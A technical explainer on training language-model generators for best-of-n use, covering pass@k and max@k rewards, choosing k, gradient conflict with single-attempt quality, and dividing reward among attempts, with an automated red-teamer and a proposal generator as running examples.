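# Reward design for training generators whose single best sampled output is used

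## One generator, many attempts, one output used

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output by running a generator several times on the same prompt and keeping one result. The generator, usually a large language model, produces n attempts, and a scorer assigns each a number. The scorer may be a test suite that runs submitted code, a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer) or another language model acting as judge. The principal, the party that wanted the output, keeps the highest-scoring attempt and discards the rest. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to improve responses without training, and ties its success to coverage, which is how often a model already produces optimal responses. Since sampling can only find responses that the generator sometimes produces, there is reason to train the generator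 with this use in mind.

A red-teamer, a model that writes prompts meant to make another model misbehave, might write sixteen attacks. A judge rates how serious each resulting failure is, and the safety team keeps the most serious finding, which is just as useful if the other fifteen attacks are weak. Similarly, a proposal generator might draft sixteen experiments for a laboratory with the budget to run one. The laboratory cares how good the chosen experiment is, and a bad draft only uses up computing time and a slot that a better draft might have filled.

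Training usually rewards a generator for the average quality of its attempts, but a generator with a higher average can produce a worse best attempt than one with a lower average.

### Measuring the best of several attempts

When the scorer gives only 0 or 1, the natural measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, then

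pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a red-teamer that breaks its target once in twenty tries has a pass@16 of 0.56. Many scorers give grades instead. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, score a program by the fraction of its unit tests that it passes. For such scores the measure is max@k, the expected highest score among k attempts:

max@k = E[max(r₁, …, r_k)]

With 0-or-1 scores max@k equals pass@k. With k = 1 it is single-attempt quality, the expected score of one attempt.

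Averages over prompts can mislead. Suppose one generator always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, while another solves each prompt on 30% of attempts. The first has the higher pass@1 (0.5 against 0.3), but its pass@16 is still 0.5, while the second's is above 0.99. The formula therefore has to be applied to each prompt before averaging.

If c of G attempts at a prompt succeed, putting c/G into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, credit the standard correction to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. The corrected estimate is the share of all subsets of k attempts that contain at least one success, or 1 − C(G − c, k)/C(G, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. With 2 successes in 16 attempts and k = 4, the corrected estimate is 0.45 and the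 naive one 0.41. The same averaging over subsets works for grades. Four attempts with scores of 40, 50, 55 and 75 have a mean of 55, but the average maximum over their six pairs, which estimates max@2, is about 64.

### Policy-gradient training

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. The trainer samples some attempts from the generator, scores them, subtracts a baseline from each score, and adjusts the generator's parameters so that attempts above the baseline become likelier and attempts below it become rarer. The signed remainder after the subtraction is the advantage, and it sets the direction and strength of the push. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, write the rule in its usual form:

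∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(a)]

Here J is the expected score, r the score of attempt a, b the baseline, and π(a) the probability that the generator produces a.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, provided the baseline does not depend on the attempt being scored. Because probabilities must sum to one, adding a constant to every score pushes all outputs up together, and on average these pushes cancel out. In a finite sample they cancel imperfectly, so a badly chosen constant adds noise. With no baseline, scores of 40, 50, 55 and 75 would push up all four attempts, including the weakest. Subtracting their mean of 55 leaves advantages of −15, −5, 0 and +20.

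The common group-based form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples G attempts per prompt, uses the group's mean score as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the four advantages above become roughly −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6. It also limits how far each update can move the generator. If all the attempts in a group score the same, the group gives no signal.

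Ordinary GRPO trains for average performance on a single attempt, not for the best of sixteen, even when it samples sixteen attempts per prompt. Walder and Karkhanis point out that rewarding each attempt independently optimises pass@1, however many attempts the trainer draws. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that extra samples do not change the expected gradient, which is still that of mean performance. A designer therefore has to distinguish three numbers: G, the number of attempts sampled per prompt in training; k, the number over which the reward is computed; and n, the number drawn in use. Ordinary training has k = 1, whatever the values of G and n.

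### Why the best differs from the average

Suppose two generators face the same prompt and their scores are normally distributed. Generator A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, while generator B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The expected best of n draws is the mean plus the standard deviation times a factor that depends only on n. That factor is 0 for one draw, about 1.03 for four and about 1.77 for sixteen.

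| Attempts drawn (n) | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 8 | 67.1 | 71.4 |
| 16 | 68.8 | 76.5 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

A leads by ten points with one attempt, the two are level with four, and B leads by nearly eight points with sixteen. The factor shows how much spread matters relative to average quality. Adding one point of standard deviation raises the expected best score as much as adding 1.77 points to the mean at n = 16, but only 0.56 points at n = 2. If success means a score of 80 or more, B succeeds at least once in about 31% of sets of sixteen attempts, compared with about 0.05% for A.

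Taking the best of several attempts helps only if scores vary among attempts at the same prompt. A generator that always scores 65 on half its prompts and 35 on the rest has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, but taking the best of sixteen attempts per prompt doesn't raise its mean. Real scores also aren't normally distributed, and when the number of attempts is large, the shape of the upper tail matters more than the standard deviation.

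Ordinary training tends to push a generator toward A. Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, with GRPO on a set of competitive programming problems. Its pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while its pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They attribute the fall to correct solutions that the original model produced rarely and the trained model almost never produces. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop on a coding benchmark, where standard reinforcement learning lowered the pass@16 of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 61.6% to 59.8%. These losses are small, but they matter because the training was supposed to improve the model, and anyone watching only pass@1 would have missed them.

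Raising the sampling temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen, is a remedy that takes less compute than retraining. Chow and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts when selection is free of error. With a learned scorer, higher temperatures lowered accuracy, probably because they produced more bad attempts that the scorer could rate too highly. Temperature also affects every choice the generator makes, whereas a training reward can encourage variety where it has improved results.

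*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why variety helps. Exactly one of two options gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0. The first option is the rewarded one with probability 0.75. Someone with a single try should always choose it, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two independent tries, always choosing the first option still yields 0.75, because a repeat adds nothing. Choosing it with probability 0.75 on each try raises the expected best reward to its maximum of 0.81. With five tries, the best mixture is close to even, about 57 to 43, and the expected best reward is 0.97. For the red-teamer, the options might be two styles of attack, when it can't tell beforehand which one will work on the target.

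Spread is worth pursuing only because generators cannot recognise the top-scoring output on hard prompts. Nishimori and colleagues show that when the payoffs are fixed and known, always choosing the better option is optimal for any number of tries. Likewise, a generator that could recognise the top-scoring output for each prompt should produce it every time, whatever n is.

Independent draws are also an inefficient way to get variety. In the two-option case, trying each option once would always succeed, while the best random mixture succeeds with probability 0.81. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, calculate that five independent attempts from one model cover five distinct kinds of solution at most 3.84% of the time. When they trained five small add-on modules for a shared model and took one attempt from each, pass@5 on Sudoku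 puzzles rose from 74.2% to 80.3%. Most work on the subject still assumes a single generator and independent attempts, which is also how people usually run best-of-n.

### Imitating the best of n is a different aim

Another body of work has a confusingly similar name but a different purpose. Best-of-n takes roughly n times as much compute as a single attempt, so some researchers train a model so that one attempt resembles the best of n. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, do this by training on the best and worst of n samples from the original model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the distribution of best-of-n outputs and train the model to match it.

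When ties are negligible, best-of-n sampling multiplies the original probability of each output by n·q^(n−1), where q is the share of the model's outputs that score lower. With n = 16, an output at the 99th percentile becomes nearly 14 times more likely, and a median output becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A model that perfectly reproduced the best-of-n distribution would beat a single attempt from the original model n times out of n + 1, or 94% of the time for n = 16.

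The two aims call for different rewards. Sessa and colleagues show that imitating the best of n amounts to maximising the logarithm of q, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. The logarithm changes a lot among bad outputs and little among good ones: moving from the 1st percentile to the median gains 3.9, and moving from the median to the 99th gains 0.7. This reward suits a model that will be sampled once. If the model will be sampled sixteen times, differences among good outputs matter more. A median attempt beats fifteen others about once in 33,000 draws, so it is hardly better than a terrible one, while an attempt at the 99th percentile wins 86% of the time.

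Perfect imitation does not harm later sampling. Sessa and colleagues note that taking the best of n from a perfect best-of-n imitator is the same as taking the best of n² from the original. If generator B perfectly imitated its own best of four, one attempt would average 65.4 and the best of four would average 76.5, which previously took sixteen attempts. In practice imitation is inexact, and they warn that minimising one of the two standard measures of the mismatch can leave a model producing only a few different outputs. A red-teamer or proposal generator that will run many times per prompt therefore needs to be trained directly for that use.

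### How training for the best attempt developed

The idea is older than its use in chatbots. Mahajan and colleagues trace it to 2018 work on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) by Bunel and colleagues, who maximised the expected reward of the best candidate among several. In general reinforcement learning, the idea starts with a preprint by Koyamada, Parmas, Kozuno and Ishii, which later papers date to either 2022 or 2023. Koyamada and colleagues gave a policy gradient for the expected maximum of several tries because they wanted an agent to explore varied actions without a separate bonus for doing so.

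Chow and colleagues applied the approach to best-of-n with language models in December 2024. Training with 32 attempts raised Gemma 2B's pass@32 on a mathematics benchmark from 60.0% to 67.0%. A separate variant raised accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% when a learned scorer picked the answer. Before either kind of training, the model produced a correct answer for 60% of the problems, but the scorer picked a correct one for fewer than half of those.

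Better gradient estimators soon followed. In early 2025, Tang and colleagues reduced the noise for the case where the reward covers every attempt in the group. Walder and Karkhanis then allowed k to be any number up to G, so a trainer could sample sixteen attempts and reward the best of four. Bagirov and colleagues extended the method to attempts sampled from a slightly older version of the generator, a common way to save compute in large training runs. By June 2026, Takashiro and colleagues had shown that several of the competing estimators were the same apart from a scale factor or a choice of baseline.

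Theory has lagged behind. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli proved in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) that learning to maximise max@k needs more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. They also proved that in tasks with several steps, the best policy may have to depend on what has already happened in the attempt, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it can depend on the current state alone.

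None of these estimators determines what k should be. Takashiro and colleagues trained with k = 2 and reported results for up to 256 attempts per problem, so practice has moved away from setting k equal to n.

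## Choosing how many attempts the reward is computed over

If k is the number of attempts the reward is computed over, rewarding the average attempt means setting k = 1, and rewarding the best of sixteen means setting k = 16. A designer can also choose any whole number in between to get some improvement in the best attempt while giving up less average quality than at k = 16.

### A small problem with an edge

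Walder and Karkhanis show the effect of k on a problem with one trainable parameter. The generator samples a value x from a normal distribution whose mean is trained and whose standard deviation is fixed at 0.1. The score is x² for x between 0 and 1 and zero outside that range, so it rises to its maximum at x = 1 and drops to zero just above that.

With one attempt, the generator should aim well short of 1, because an overshoot loses everything. With sixteen attempts an overshoot wastes only one of them, and another attempt will probably land just below the edge. Walder and Karkhanis plot the best mean moving toward 1 as k grows. Solving their problem numerically gives these values:

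| k in training | Best mean | Attempts past the edge | Single-attempt quality | Expected best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 8% | 0.66 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 27% | 0.59 | 0.967 |
| 16 | 0.985 | 44% | 0.47 | 0.971 |

At k = 16, nearly half the attempts are worthless, but this is the right policy for someone who will keep only the best of sixteen. The spread of the attempts is fixed here, so a larger k changes only where they are centered. The equivalent for a red-teamer would be to prefer attacks that usually fail outright but cause a serious failure when they work.

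Most of the gain in the expected best of sixteen comes from raising k from 1 to 4, which adds 0.023 and lowers single-attempt quality by 0.07. Raising k from 4 to 16 adds another 0.004 and lowers single-attempt quality by a further 0.12. Someone who draws sixteen attempts but also has some use for a single attempt might reasonably stop at 4.

### What training on the average does

Bagirov and colleagues used k = 1 in the GRPO run that raised pass@1 and lowered pass@128 on the programming problems of CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, which they kept out of training, pass@1 also rose, from 21.1% to 26.8%, and pass@128 fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. The trained model's outputs also became less random, and many more of them were almost fully predictable.

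The loss at large numbers of attempts is common but not inevitable. Bagirov and colleagues also measured max@128, here the expected share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs. On CodeContests it fell from 0.710 to 0.688 after one pass through the training data and recovered only to 0.696 after four. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 0.598 to 0.586 and then rose to 0.609, above where it started. They suspect that LiveCodeBench would still show a decline with more than 128 attempts.

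The kind of score mattered more than the number of attempts, k. When Bagirov and colleagues replaced partial credit with a score of 1 for programs that passed every test and 0 for the rest, training with ordinary GRPO lowered the model's pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 9.2% and its pass@128 from 54.1% to 22.7%. A designer who sees poor results at k = 1 should therefore check whether the score is too coarse before attributing them to k.

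### What a larger k does

Walder and Karkhanis provide the most direct comparison of different values of k. They trained two open models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Every run sampled sixteen attempts per prompt, and only k changed. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved.

| Model | k in training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
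|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 42.6 |
| | 2 | 21.5 | 32.9 | 45.3 |
| | 4 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 47.1 |
| | 8 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 |
| | 16 | 19.5 | 31.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| | 2 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| | 4 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| | 8 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| | 16 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 58.6 |

On MATH, raising k from 1 to 8 lowered Gemma's pass@1 by about 1.5 points and raised its pass@16 by nearly 6. Llama's pass@1 fell by 2.5 points and its pass@16 rose by 5. The tradeoff was better still for Gemma on programming problems, where its pass@16 rose from 61.0% to 71.9% and its pass@1 fell from 37.7% to 35.8%. Llama's pass@16 on those problems rose from 72.8% to 79.3%, and its pass@1 fell from 67.4% to 63.6%. As in the toy problem, a moderate k gave much of the benefit. On MATH, k = 4 gave Gemma over three quarters of the pass@16 gain, but gave Llama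 only about half.

The rows for k = 16 use the method of Tang and colleagues, which computes the reward over every attempt in the group. For both models, these rows trail k = 8 by more than three points on pass@16, where one would expect them to be best. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise. Their estimator averages over all 12,870 subsets of eight that can be drawn from sixteen attempts, but there is only one subset of sixteen. Matching k to n is therefore a poor rule when it makes k equal to the group size G.

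These figures are averages over three runs with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points, so differences of about a point are within the noise. For any generator, going from two attempts to four can gain at most twice as much as going from one to two. The Llama model trained at k = 1 gains 0.7 points from its second attempt and 1.9 from the next two, so its figures cannot all be exact. The differences in pass@16 between k = 1 and k = 8 are several times larger than a point.

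Walder and Karkhanis also compared their method with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable output. With the best of the several bonus strengths they tried, Gemma reached a pass@1 of 20.9% on MATH, about the same as with training at k = 8, but a pass@16 of only 44.0%. Unlike a reward computed over k attempts, the bonus rewards variety even when it doesn't produce a better answer.

On harder tasks, a larger k can even improve the single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis trained the same two models on the easier public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids. At k = 1, Gemma hardly learned. It found a correct answer at least once during training for 12% of the training puzzles, and its pass@1 on held-out puzzles was 2.0%, with a pass@16 of 8.2%. At k = 8, it found an answer for 84% of the training puzzles, and its held-out pass@1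 was 26.7%, with a pass@16 of 44.5%. The same change in k raised Llama's pass@1 from 3.3% to 29.7%. Pass@1 probably improved because the larger k kept the generator trying different answers until it found some that worked.

Bagirov and colleagues report less encouraging results. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with five methods that reward the best of several attempts. They sampled eight attempts per prompt, so none of the methods could compute the reward over more than eight. All five raised pass@1 on CodeContests, but at 128 attempts only their own method beat the untrained model, with 55.3% against 54.1%. The other four scored between 47.2% and 52.8%, and the lowest was the estimator that Walder and Karkhanis had favoured. The untrained model overtook that estimator by the fourth attempt, another method by the sixteenth and the remaining two by the sixty-fourth. The five methods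 differ in how they divide the reward among attempts and how they treat attempts from a slightly older version of the generator, so k alone does not explain the spread.

### Why single-attempt quality can fall

For a single prompt with 0-or-1 scores, pass@1 and pass@k cannot pull in different directions. Whatever raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, raises both. Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

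∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇pass@1

so the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a weight that is never negative. Yet pass@1 fell in most of the experiments above. The explanation lies in how the weight varies from prompt to prompt:

| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
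| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |

At k = 8, a prompt that the generator solves 5% of the time gets about ninety times the weight of one it solves half the time. This is reasonable if eight attempts are available, since the easier prompt has a pass@8 of 0.996 and can barely improve. The weight is above 1 for prompts with a success rate below about 26% and below 1 for the rest. At k = 16, the threshold is about 17%.

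Extra weight on hard prompts can do harm because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving on one can make it worse at another. An example adapted from Nishimori and colleagues' two-option case shows how. Suppose three quarters of a red-teamer's targets are vulnerable only to one style of attack and the rest only to another, and nothing in the prompt indicates which kind of target it faces. If the red-teamer uses the first style 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.9 on the common targets and 0.1 on the rare ones.

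Using the first style more often helps on each common target as much as it hurts on each rare one. At k = 1, the update favours the first style because common targets outnumber rare ones three to one. At k = 2, the weights are 0.2 for common targets and 1.8 for rare ones. Multiplying these by the targets' shares, 0.75 and 0.25, gives 0.15 and 0.45, so the update favours the second style. If training continues until the first style is used 75% of the time, pass@2 rises from 0.79 to 0.81 and pass@1 falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

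Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, turn this into a general condition. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. Each prompt x also has an agreement score a(x), the inner product of its own pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. A positive score means that a small step to improve this prompt would also raise average pass@1, and a negative score means that it would lower it. Writing w(x) for the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1), a small pass@k update lowers pass@1 when

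E[w(x) · a(x)] < 0

where the average runs over prompts. In the red-teaming example the agreement score is 0.5 for common targets and −0.5 for rare ones. The plain average is 0.25, but the average weighted for k = 2 is −0.15.

The unweighted average of the agreement scores cannot be negative, because it equals the squared length of the average gradient. Pass@1 and pass@k therefore conflict only if some prompts have negative scores and the weights concentrate on those prompts. If the gradients of the hard prompts agree with the rest, a larger k raises both pass@1 and pass@k, which may be what happened on the ARC puzzles.

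Barakat and colleagues also derive a value of k beyond which conflict is certain. Suppose a share q of prompts interfere, each with a success rate of at most ε, while every other prompt has a success rate of at least δ, a larger number. Let S be the ratio between the greatest possible agreement of a helpful prompt and the smallest disagreement of an interfering one. The gradients then conflict whenever k exceeds

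k* = 1 + log(S(1 − q)/q) / log((1 − ε)/(1 − δ))

With q = 0.1, S = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is about 8. Doubling the share of interfering prompts lowers it to 6.7. Few designers will be able to measure S, and conflict can begin well below the threshold, so the formula is more useful for showing that the safe k falls as the share of interfering prompts grows or the gap in difficulty widens. The formula assumes that the interfering prompts are the hard ones, which Barakat and colleagues concede may not hold.

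They looked for the effect in two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1. From a sample of 2,000 MATH problems, they selected those that a model nearly always solved and those it almost never did, then estimated each problem's agreement score. The 8-billion-parameter model had 464 easy and 86 hard problems. The hard ones mostly had negative scores, and pass@k's weighting changed the average score from positive to negative. For the smaller model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. Leaving out problems of middling difficulty makes conflict easier to find, and the gradients covered only the model's final hidden layer. These results therefore show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it matters.

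Barakat and colleagues provide better evidence from a full training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, with k = 8 for 500 steps and repeated the run five times. Pass@8 on 500 held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, began at about 0.03, was negative by step 125 and ended at −0.25. Pass@1 fell below its starting point, whereas the tables of Walder and Karkhanis only show it ending lower than it would have with k = 1. The trade-off was also worse than theirs, since pass@1 fell by more than pass@8 rose. One likely reason is that the model already solved 84% of problems within eight attempts, which left little room to improve.

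Graded scores can also make the two gradients conflict on a single prompt, where they always agree if scores are 0 or 1. The toy problem amounts to one prompt with a graded score, and moving from k = 1 to k = 16 cuts its single-attempt quality from 0.66 to 0.47. When a judge rates attacks or proposals on a scale, some loss of average quality may therefore be part of what the principal is asking for, and a better mix of prompts will not remove it.

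### Prompts that are never solved

The weight on a prompt grows as its success rate falls, but it multiplies a signal that has to come from the attempts, and a group without a success gives no signal at any k. A large k is therefore not most useful on prompts that the generator almost never solves. With G = 16, about one group in seven contains a success when the success rate is 1%, and about one in sixty-three when it is 0.1%.

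In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of raising k. They gathered mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and trained the model on them with eight attempts per problem. Raising k lowered the average reward, as expected, but it also lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts, which a larger k was supposed to raise.

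Some of the problems were solvable. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% goes 128 attempts without a success about half the time, and ordinary training on this set raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%. When successes are this rare, training needs to learn as much as possible from each one, and Qu and colleagues argue that pass@k training does the reverse. It gives part of the reward to failed attempts that share a group with a success, because any subset of k attempts containing the success counts as solved. In a group of eight with one success, a failed attempt earns three sevenths as much as the successful one at k = 4, before any baseline is subtracted. This keeps the generator from settling too early on one kind of answer, but it also narrows the difference in reward between successful and failed attempts.

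In the ARC experiment, by contrast, training stalled at k = 1 and progressed at k = 8. The two experiments used different models, tasks and estimators, so they are only loosely comparable. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the generator solved some ARC puzzles from the start, often enough for training with a larger k to build on, while most groups in the other experiment contained no successes.

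Other remedies change the signal itself. Qu and colleagues added the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt, choosing the shortest opening from which the model could succeed at least once, and mixed these prompts with the original ones. Pass@16 on the original problems, without the openings, reached 42.5%. The approach helped most when the training set combined easier and hard problems. Adding a thousand easier problems had lowered pass@16 on the hard ones to 25.1%, and the partial solutions raised it to 36.4%. A graded score helps in a similar way where partial success is meaningful, because it lets the trainer compare attempts that fall short, such as a program that passes three tests out of ten or an attack that gets the target to comply halfway.

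### Smaller updates at larger k

Raising k can also slow training. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, compared k = 4, 8 and 16 on maze puzzles. All three eventually reached a high reward, but larger values of k took longer. The researchers attribute the delay to the advantages shrinking as k grows.

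Their version, like GRPO, divides each advantage by a standard deviation, here that of the scores of all possible subsets of k attempts. The sum of the advantages' absolute values measures how strongly a prompt contributes to the update. With 32 attempts per prompt, this sum peaks at 32 for k = 1, on prompts where half the attempts succeed. It peaks at about 10 for k = 4, where a quarter succeed, and at about 5 for k = 8, where roughly one in seven succeeds. Raising k shifts the emphasis to harder prompts, as it should, but also makes the whole update several times weaker.

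A higher learning rate makes up for this. Chen and colleagues found that with k = 8, raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ made training faster than it had been with k = 4. A comparison of k values at a single learning rate is therefore partly a comparison of step sizes, and a run with a large k that seems to have failed may only need more time or larger steps.

### Changing k during training

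Since k is a setting in the reward, it can change partway through a run. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. This model matched the pass@1 of a model trained at k = 1 throughout, and scored higher at every larger number of attempts they measured. The model finds more kinds of solution in the first stage, then becomes more likely to produce the reliable ones in the second.

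Chen and colleagues followed pass@k training with pass@1 training on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. The figures are percentages for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k only | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

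Much of the smaller model's large improvement comes from one family of puzzles, labelled "crypto", where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second stage. The larger model had already reached 95.8% on that family with pass@1 training alone, and its overall gain from the two-stage schedule was only 1.6 points. Some of the benefit may also come from additional training, since the second stage continued from an already trained model. Still, the results are in the same direction as those of Walder and Karkhanis, and nothing in either experiment suggests that starting with a larger k harms final single-attempt quality.

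A schedule that ends at k = 1 is less useful when only the best of several outputs is used, because its last stage trains the generator to answer in a single attempt, which it will never have to do. The schedule suits a generator that will sometimes have only one attempt.

### A procedure for setting k

1. Find out how many attempts the principal will really draw, and set k to that number if G can be about twice as large. If n and G are both 16, start with k = 8, which gave the better pass@16 in the experiments of Walder and Karkhanis. If n is 128, matching it is probably too expensive. Use the largest k that leaves G at twice its size, and judge the result at 128 attempts.

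2. Sample the untrained generator on the training prompts and estimate each prompt's success rate. Where no attempt succeeds, change the score or the prompt, because no value of k will help. If most of the others already succeed more than half the time, a large k will leave little to learn from, and harder prompts would be a better investment.

3. Decide how much single-attempt quality the application needs. Barakat and colleagues list the usual reasons for keeping it: limits on cost and delay, prompts without a reliable scorer, and the need for a fallback. The share of requests that will get only one attempt turns this into arithmetic. With the Gemma figures for MATH, k = 8 beats k = 1 unless more than 79% of requests get one attempt and the rest get sixteen. With the Llama figures the limit is 67%. In the run by Barakat and colleagues, the trained model beats its own starting point only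 if fewer than about 41% of requests get one attempt and the rest get eight. A red-teamer that always runs in batches may need no minimum at all.

4. Log pass@1 and pass@n together on held-out prompts, or single-attempt quality and max@n if the scores are graded. Estimate both from the same attempts, and draw well over n per prompt. Barakat and colleagues drew 32 to estimate pass@8, and kept the prompts and the random seed the same at every checkpoint. Splitting the results by difficulty helps to find the cause of a decline, since interference should appear as losses on easy prompts alongside gains on hard ones.

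5. If single-attempt quality falls below the minimum, go back to the last acceptable checkpoint and halve k, or finish with a period at k = 1. If pass@n fails to rise, first check how many groups have no successes and whether the learning rate is too low for the chosen k. In the run by Barakat and colleagues, a rule allowing pass@1 to fall by at most one point would have kept the checkpoint at step 250, which already had 1.2 of the eventual 1.65 points of improvement in pass@8.

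## Dividing the reward among the attempts

The best score in a group is a result of the whole group, but a policy-gradient update requires a reward for each attempt. A trainer can give every attempt the group's best score, reward only the highest-scoring attempt, or reward each attempt by how much it raises the group's best score. The choice affects how noisy the update is, and one of these rules can push training in the wrong direction.

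Suppose a red-teamer writes G = 4 attacks on the same target, a judge scores them 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the trainer wants to reward the best of k = 2. Ordinary training subtracts the mean of 0.4, leaving −0.4, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.5, so it encourages the attack that scored 0.5. Correctly dividing the best-of-two reward slightly discourages that attack.

### Giving every attempt the group's best score

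The simplest rule follows directly from the definition of max@k. The expected best score is a sum over all possible groups, in which each group's best score counts in proportion to the group's probability. For independent attempts that probability is the product π(a₁)·…·π(a_k). Differentiating a product yields one term per factor, so

∇max@k = E[max(r₁, …, r_k) · (∇log π(a₁) + … + ∇log π(a_k))]

Every attempt in the group gets the same multiplier, the group's best score. The average update is exactly right because good attempts raise the best scores of their groups, so they get larger multipliers on average.

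Within a single group, though, the payment depends mostly on the other attempts. There are three ways to split the four attacks into two pairs, and they lead to these payments:

| Pairs | Attack scoring 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 0.2, 0.5 with 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 with 0.5, 0.2 with 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 with 0.9, 0.2 with 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

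In the last row, the useless attack gets the same reward as the best one. Subtracting the average of the two pairs' scores, 0.7, still leaves the useless attack with +0.2, while the attack that scored 0.5 gets −0.2.

The problem gets worse as k grows. If the red-teamer that breaks its target once in twenty tries makes sixteen attempts and at least one succeeds, all sixteen receive a reward of 1. Among the attempts rewarded this way, failures outnumber successes by about ten to one.

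Chen and colleagues nevertheless made this rule work. They split the attempts at each prompt into separate groups of k and gave every attempt its group's advantage. Pass@k on their test puzzles kept rising, whereas it barely improved under ordinary training. They then reduced the noise by reusing attempts in overlapping groups. They drew 32 of these groups at random from 32 attempts and added up each attempt's advantages. This worked better than splitting the same number of attempts into separate groups, and it came close to the results of 128 attempts in separate groups, which take four times as much computation to generate.

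### Paying only the winner

Rewarding the best attempt with its score and the others with nothing can reverse the direction of training, because the best attempt receives too much reward. This scheme seems natural because the principal uses only the best attempt, and it does remove the undeserved reward for weak attempts.

Suppose a red-teamer nearly always uses a safe attack that scores about 0.5, but occasionally tries a risky one that scores 1 on one try in five and 0 otherwise. The trainer pairs up the attacks and rewards only the winner of each pair, with its full score. A safe attack usually meets another safe attack and wins half the time, so its average reward is 0.25. A risky attack wins only when it works, so its average reward is 0.2. Training therefore pushes the red-teamer further toward the safe attack. But the risky attack should become more common, because the expected best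 score is 0.6 for a pair with one of each and 0.5 for two safe attacks.

The safe attack receives a reward of 0.5 for beating another attack, even though the principal would have lost almost nothing by using the other attack instead.

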